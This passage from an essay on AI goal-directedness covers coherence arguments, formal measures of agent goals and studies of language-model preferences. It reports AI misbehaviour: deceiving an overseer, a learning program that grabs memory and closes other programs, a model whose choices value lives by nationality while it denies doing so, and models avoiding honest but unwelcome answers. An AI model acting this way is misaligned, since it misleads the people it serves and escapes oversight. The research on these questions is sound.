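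Showing that such a function exists is much easier than getting it into a machine, as Leike and colleagues warned about a similar one. The critic suggests training the profit-seeker first, then training a second AI to imitate it except where the first breaks the rules. At a naive estimate, this would double the cost of training, which is a lot of money but an amount developers could pay. Another method, called MONA, rewards an AI for the immediate result of each step plus an overseer's opinion of the step, so the AI gains nothing from a plan whose payoff comes later unless the overseer approves of it.

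Judging actions is often slower than judging results. A trading firm knows its profit at the end of the day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Judging actions also becomes harder as AIs become more capable, because an overseer may not be able to tell when an AI is deceiving her. The critic accepts that imitation would not help if the profit-seeker were powerful enough to kill everyone before the second training run. The proposal is meant for AIs at about human level.

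A preference about actions may be too weak to restrain an AI that also cares about results. Suppose a trading AI values each dollar of profit at 1 and breaking the law at −1,000. It will turn down an illegal trade that earns $500 but accept one that earns $5,000. If the AI instead wants to break as few laws as possible over its lifetime, its preference is again about results, and it might break one law today to avoid breaking ten next year. To prevent both, we would have to make it care about not breaking the law now, and care enough that no profit could outweigh that.

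Developers can also limit what an AI's preferences cover. The May 2026 critic points out that chess programs consider only legal moves. They play far better than any human without hacking or insulting their opponents. They play without waste but have no preferences about anything outside the game. Many companies would be happy with an AI programmer or accountant limited in this way, and would not want one that might seize their servers to do its job better.

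Limits like these are less certain to hold when an AI learns. One commenter on Shah's post describes how a chess program might come to shut down other programs even though it has no information about them. Searching for good moves takes memory. When a computer runs out of memory, the operating system may close another program to free some up, and the chess program can then search further and play better. If the chess program also learns how to search, training might reinforce a habit of using up the memory early in the game. The program would then have acquired resources at the expense of other programs while only searching for chess moves. A programmer could prevent this by capping the memory, as another commenter replies, but she would have to think of doing so first.

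The critic expects companies to prefer AIs with limits as long as they want customers' trust, but worries that a race to build superintelligence could change that. It is also uncertain whether an AI would keep its limits while improving itself. A person who resents having to ask a colleague for permission would gladly drop that rule, but she would not want to stop being kind to her partner if she regards that kindness as part of who she is. We don't know how to ensure that an AI regards its limits the way she regards that kindness.

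### Is the argument circular?

Some defenders of the coherence argument say they never meant to count the twitching robot's behavior as coherent. They define a coherent agent as one that effectively brings about future results. One commenter objects that this makes the argument that coherent agents are goal-directed partly circular. We began by asking what would happen to an agent that does well by its own preferences, whatever those are. If we now judge it by whether it steers the future, we replace its standard with ours, and an agent that doesn't want to steer the future can reasonably say that it is doing well by its own preferences.

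Another participant thinks critics define "coherence arguments" too narrowly. This participant uses the phrase for a wide range of arguments, including Yudkowsky's argument about training, and thinks many of them do support goal-directed behavior. The objector replies that Yudkowsky has combined a prediction about training with a separate claim about preferences. The prediction is that developers will keep training AIs on long tasks and rewarding them for results, which selects for AIs that are good at steering toward results. The claim is that AIs that are very good at this will behave like expected utility maximizers, with consistent preferences. People have usually used "coherence argument" to mean only the second.

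Part of this dispute is about words. Yudkowsky's argument isn't circular if it openly includes the prediction that developers will grade AIs mainly on what they achieve. We can look for evidence about that prediction in what AI companies reward, what their customers pay for and what regulators allow. If companies began to grade AIs mainly on how they do their work, the prediction would be wrong even if every theorem about consistent preferences were true.

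## How can a system's own goal be told from one fitted to its behavior?

Knowing what developers reward tells us little about a particular AI unless we can also find out what it has come to want. Richard Ngo, the commenter who objected to Grace's explanation of preferences, complains that nobody has said what makes a real agent a coherent maximizer of expected utility, beyond behavior that fits some utility function.

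Ngo compares utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when the points run out. We could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better. Real people also die if they take too much damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo replies that proving doctors should treat the sick as if they had health points would be a great advance, because it would help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agrees, but says a doctor who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would go wrong, because health points have nothing to do with cells or tissues. Ngo thinks that people who design AIs by reasoning about utilities make a similar mistake.

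Most attempts to say more about an agent's goals still start from its behavior, but they require a goal to do more than fit.

### Is the goal simpler than the behavior?

The function fitted to the twitching robot just restates the robot's policy as a goal, so it takes about as long to write down as the policy does. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, rules out such goals by measuring how agent-like a policy π is as follows:

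g(π) = max over u and M of [ min K(π′) − K(u, M) ].

K(x) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces x. u is the utility function. M is a programming language that determines which hypotheses about the world the agent finds simple, and so what it expects to happen. The minimum is over every policy π′ whose expected utility, given those expectations, is at least as high as π's.

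Suppose a chess program wins most of its games. We can state the goal of winning, along with suitable expectations, in 1,000 bits, and no program shorter than 50,000 bits wins as often. The goal then scores the difference, 49,000. Now suppose an agent follows a table someone filled in at random. The table might take a million bits to write down, but the utility function fitted to it would take about as many, so it scores about zero. A short goal scores no higher, because the table achieves it so poorly that some short program does just as well. A goal fitted to the twitching robot also scores close to zero, since "always twitch" is a very short program.

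The formula also counts contrived beliefs against an interpretation. If we say that Howard refuses the injection because he expects a saucer of mud in return, describing that expectation adds to K(u, M).

Nobody can calculate this score in practice, because it requires a search over every utility function and every programming language. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that is easier to estimate. They compare two ways of arriving at a policy: choosing rewards at random and finding the best policy for them, or simply choosing a policy at random. The measure is

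G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random policy).

Suppose a machine holds either an apple or a banana, and each day it can keep its fruit or swap it for the other kind. It has four possible policies, so each has a 1 in 4 chance of being picked at random. If we assign random rewards to holding each fruit, one fruit will be better, and the best policy is to keep that one and swap the other. "Keep apples and swap bananas" is therefore best half the time, so its G is 1/2 divided by 1/4, or 2. "Always keep" and "always swap" are never best, so their G is 0. If rewards could also depend on the act of swapping, "always swap" would sometimes be best, and its G would be above 0.

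Xu and Rivera also favor simple goals by using rewards that are zero in most situations, since these take less space to write down. In larger environments, they train a classifier to guess how a policy came about. In small artificial environments, the classifier tended to pick out policies that kept moving through states with many exits, as expected from Turner's theorems about keeping options open. The results for a taxi-driving game were inconclusive. When Xu and Rivera randomly altered trained policies so that the taxi stayed put less often, the classifier rated them as more goal-directed than policies that had learned to deliver passengers, so it may have been detecting movement instead of goals.

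### Can simplicity tell a goal from a mistake?

Even a simple goal may be the wrong one if the agent makes mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which represents how it turns wants into actions, including any biases. Together they must produce the agent's policy π, so p(R) = π. Some planner satisfies this equation for any reward function, because a planner can ignore the rewards and simply follow π. So Howard could want anything and still behave as he does.

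We might hope that the correct pair is the simplest. But Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in any reasonable programming language, three absurd pairs are about as short as the shortest pair that fits. Applied to Howard, they are:

| What Howard wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what he does | He always picks the best action |
| Nothing | He would act this way whatever he wanted |
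| To do anything except what he does | He always picks the worst action |

The proof starts with the shortest pair that fits. Running that pair gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the absurd pairs. Each absurd pair is therefore at most a few lines longer than the shortest one.

A sensible account of Howard might be that he wants to live but sometimes lets fear stop him. We can reverse everything he wants and reverse his planner so that it treats good results as bad ones. The reversed account fits his behavior equally well and is about as short, so we can't use simplicity to determine even whether he wants to live or to die. Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to expect, but do not prove, that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones. A full account of someone's biases would have to include many details, such as why irrelevant numbers affect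 what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

So we still can't tell a change of end from a mistake, which is the distinction Korsgaard found missing from pure instrumentalism. More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the man would do in every situation, including booking the appointment and saying afterwards that he regrets refusing. His plans and regrets are evidence of what he wants only if we assume something about how they relate to it, for instance that people usually make plans to get what they want.

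Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". They think people must share some of them, because people often agree about who is behaving irrationally. Despite the name, these assumptions can be rules of interpretation, like Lewis's, rather than limits on ends.

Kosoy thinks behavior can reveal an agent's utility function, and her measure excludes all three absurd accounts of Howard. If he wants to do exactly what he does, his goal takes as long to describe as his policy. If he wants nothing, every policy satisfies him equally, including very short ones. If he wants to do anything except what he does, almost any short program would satisfy him better than his own policy. The measure excludes these accounts because it favors goals that the agent is good at achieving, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, however bad.

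But this works less well for a single lapse by an otherwise competent person. Suppose most of what Howard does helps keep him alive. "Stay alive" is a short description of his goal, but "stay alive and never have an injection" is only slightly longer. A program that achieved the longer goal equally well would also have to refuse injections, so it would be slightly longer too. The two goals may then score about the same. Kosoy acknowledges that we can presumably infer a utility function with near-perfect accuracy only as an agent's score becomes infinite. Such an agent already acts optimally, so we would be sure of an agent's goal only if it made no mistakes.

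### Does the goal predict the behavior?

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn his idea into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a policy π and a utility function U, it is

MEG(π) = max over q of E[ Σ (log q(action) − log 1/n) ].

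Here n is the number of actions available at each decision, and q is a prediction of what the agent will do. Each level of average utility an agent could achieve has one prediction, the most random behavior that achieves it. The sum runs over the agent's decisions, and E is the average when the agent follows π. So the score measures how much better we can predict the agent by assuming that it pursues U, with some degree of skill, than by guessing at random.

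In their example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and walks toward it 80% of the time. If we suppose it wants the cheese, our best prediction is that it will go toward the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability we gave to what it did is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two actions.

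This method allows for mistakes, so we can say that the first mouse wants the cheese even though it fails to get it 20% of the time. But the method treats mistakes as random, with worse ones less likely. Suppose a mouse wants the cheese but is so frightened of the right-hand side that it always goes left. It gets the cheese half the time, as it would by moving at random, so it scores 0 for pursuing cheese. Much like Howard, it has an end and a fear that stops it from taking the means, but we couldn't tell this from its score.

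A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the score measures how unlikely a result is to be accidental, and always missing the cheese is as unlikely as always finding it. They suggest that one could make the score negative when an agent does worse than chance. That would help if we had chosen in advance to test only whether the mouse wants cheese. But if we also consider whether it wants to avoid cheese, it gets a high positive score for that goal.

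When we don't know an agent's goal, we take its highest score across a chosen set of utility functions, so the result depends on the set. The mouse that always goes left scores 0 if utility can depend only on whether it gets the cheese, but 0.69 if utility can depend on which way it goes. If we allow every function of an agent's actions, any policy that never randomizes gets the highest possible score, including the twitching robot's. MacDermott and colleagues can avoid this by not letting utility depend on actions. They point out that measuring how far a language model pursues the text it produces would tell us little, since that text is its action. The set can also be too narrow to include the agent's goal. A mouse looking for water may score 0 if we measure only cheese.

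In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that an agent in a grid had to reach. The agent still did as well as it could, but its score for pursuing that area fell, because reaching the area had become easier and so was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

A high score also doesn't show that an agent values something as an end rather than as a means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect one result only through an earlier one, the agent scores at least as high for pursuing the earlier result as for pursuing the later one. If a mouse can feed its young only by collecting cheese, it scores at least as high for seeking cheese as for feeding its young.

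### Choices between outcomes fixed in advance

Researchers can test a language model's preferences by writing a list of outcomes and asking the model to choose between many pairs from it. Since the same outcome appears in several pairs, the model's choices can form a cycle, and redescribing the outcomes afterwards can't remove it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot. The models had to answer "A" or "B," and the researchers presented each pair in both orders.

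The researchers then fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

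These functions described the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. A model that chose between each pair at random would have cyclic preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in less than 1%. Their preferences over gambles also came closer to what expected utility theory requires. Mazeika and colleagues then asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This result shows more than a good fit, because the researchers had fitted the utilities to a different kind of answer.

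Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have wanted. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. We have to decide whether its denial or its pattern of choices is better evidence of what it prefers.

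We also have to decide which of a model's habits are mistakes. If a model always answers "A," averaging over both orders of the options makes it appear indifferent between all the outcomes. Its choices are also consistent with a strong preference for answering "A." Treating the habit as a bias is sensible, but this is an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say we need, and the researchers cannot derive it from the answers.

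Forcing a model to answer can also hide gaps in its preferences. The woman who had no preference between her wedding album and the Fabergé egg would still have to name one. Mazeika and colleagues interpret confident, consistent answers as a sign that a model's preferences are becoming complete, but such answers don't show what the model would do if it could decline to choose.

Models may also give different answers when the wording of a question changes. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) observes that most studies use only one wording, and finds inconsistencies in models' answers to moral dilemmas when it uses several. This is a serious problem for studies that infer a model's values from a single questionnaire. It is less damaging to Mazeika and colleagues' results, which, according to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), hold up across seven languages and changes in phrasing and labels.

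A more demanding test is to change the outcomes themselves. If a model prefers a clean river to a new library, it should also prefer an even cleaner river to the library. In *Incoherent Values*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences extend to new cases in this way. They wrote seven versions of 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared each version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed if it never became less likely to choose an outcome as the outcome improved.

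| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |

Models of every size did better when given time to reason, but the largest was less consistent than the medium-sized one. The test is strict, since a drop from 50% to 48% at one step counts as a failure. It also assumes that we know which version is better, so a model that sincerely and consistently preferred a dirtier river would fail. Ajayi and colleagues reduced this risk by dropping outcomes whose versions another AI model could not reliably rank, and they also asked the tested models to compare the versions directly.

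### Do models act on these preferences?

A model can say that it prefers one imaginary outcome to another without having to act on that preference. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They were usually more likely to choose the shorter version when the task was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. In another experiment, all 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers the person asking would not welcome.

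Wang and colleagues also let models write about whatever they liked, then constructed questions that would prompt similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these questions to ordinary ones. What the models did when left alone therefore predicted what they chose later, which is the sort of independent evidence we would look for in a person.

More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, which seems to conflict with Ajayi and colleagues' finding. But Wang and colleagues compared models of very different ability from ten companies, while Ajayi and colleagues' figures cover three sizes of one model. The tests also measure different things. A model could rank a fixed list of tasks without cycles and still respond erratically when one task becomes slightly more attractive. Wang and colleagues mention another 2026 study, by Yamin and colleagues, that found only moderate coherence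 in models' revealed preferences.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder to get what they said they preferred. They offered models highly preferred outcomes in return for high-quality work. None of the models did better on any task than when offered outcomes they disliked, or nothing. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that a model's preferences motivate it outside those choices.

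The models may instead have already been doing their best, or they may not have believed the offers. The result still matters to Korsgaard's question because, on her account, willing an end includes setting yourself to take the means. If a model ranks an outcome highly but does nothing more to bring it about, it may not have that outcome as an end. Or it may have the end and be failing to pursue it, as Howard may be when he refuses the injection.

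### Could evidence from inside the model help?

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities inside the models. They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activity in a model's hidden layers, to predict the utility of an outcome. The probe used the model's representation of that outcome alone, without the alternative. In larger models, it accounted for the model's choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to those choices.

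This is evidence that the fitted utilities correspond to something in the model, which need not be true of the ones and zeros we assigned to Maurice's choices. But it doesn't show that the model uses this information to choose, because a model trained on human writing has probably learned which outcomes people tend to like, and the probe may be detecting that. A probe might also find the twitching robot's model of the world, even though the robot never uses it. To show that an internal state produces a model's choices, researchers would have to change the state and see whether the choices change accordingly, preferably in long tasks as well as in answers of "A" or "B."

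Suppose we could do this for Howard, and found a state that had led him to book the appointment and travel to the clinic. If that state was unchanged when he refused the injection, we would have good reason to say that he still wanted to live but failed to act on it. If it had disappeared when he saw the needle, his goal would have changed. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof does not rule out this kind of evidence, because it concerns what we can infer from a policy, and two agents with the same policy can work differently inside. We would still need assumptions about which states are wants and which are fears that interfere with them, but we could check those assumptions against how the states affect one another as well as against what Howard does.

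Evidence like this could show that an AI has ends without showing that it is a coherent maximizer. We might find many separate drives that influence its choices in different situations, with no single ranking behind them. Ngo expects a good account of goals will have to describe concepts, instincts and desires, and the part each plays in an agent's thinking. Adam Shimi, who also replied to Grace, is more optimistic about utility functions. Shimi thinks they could capture most of what matters about goal-directedness if we used facts about how agents think to limit which functions we consider. Ngo answers that early AI researchers tried to translate concepts into mathematical formalisms and failed badly, but admits the comparison is loose.
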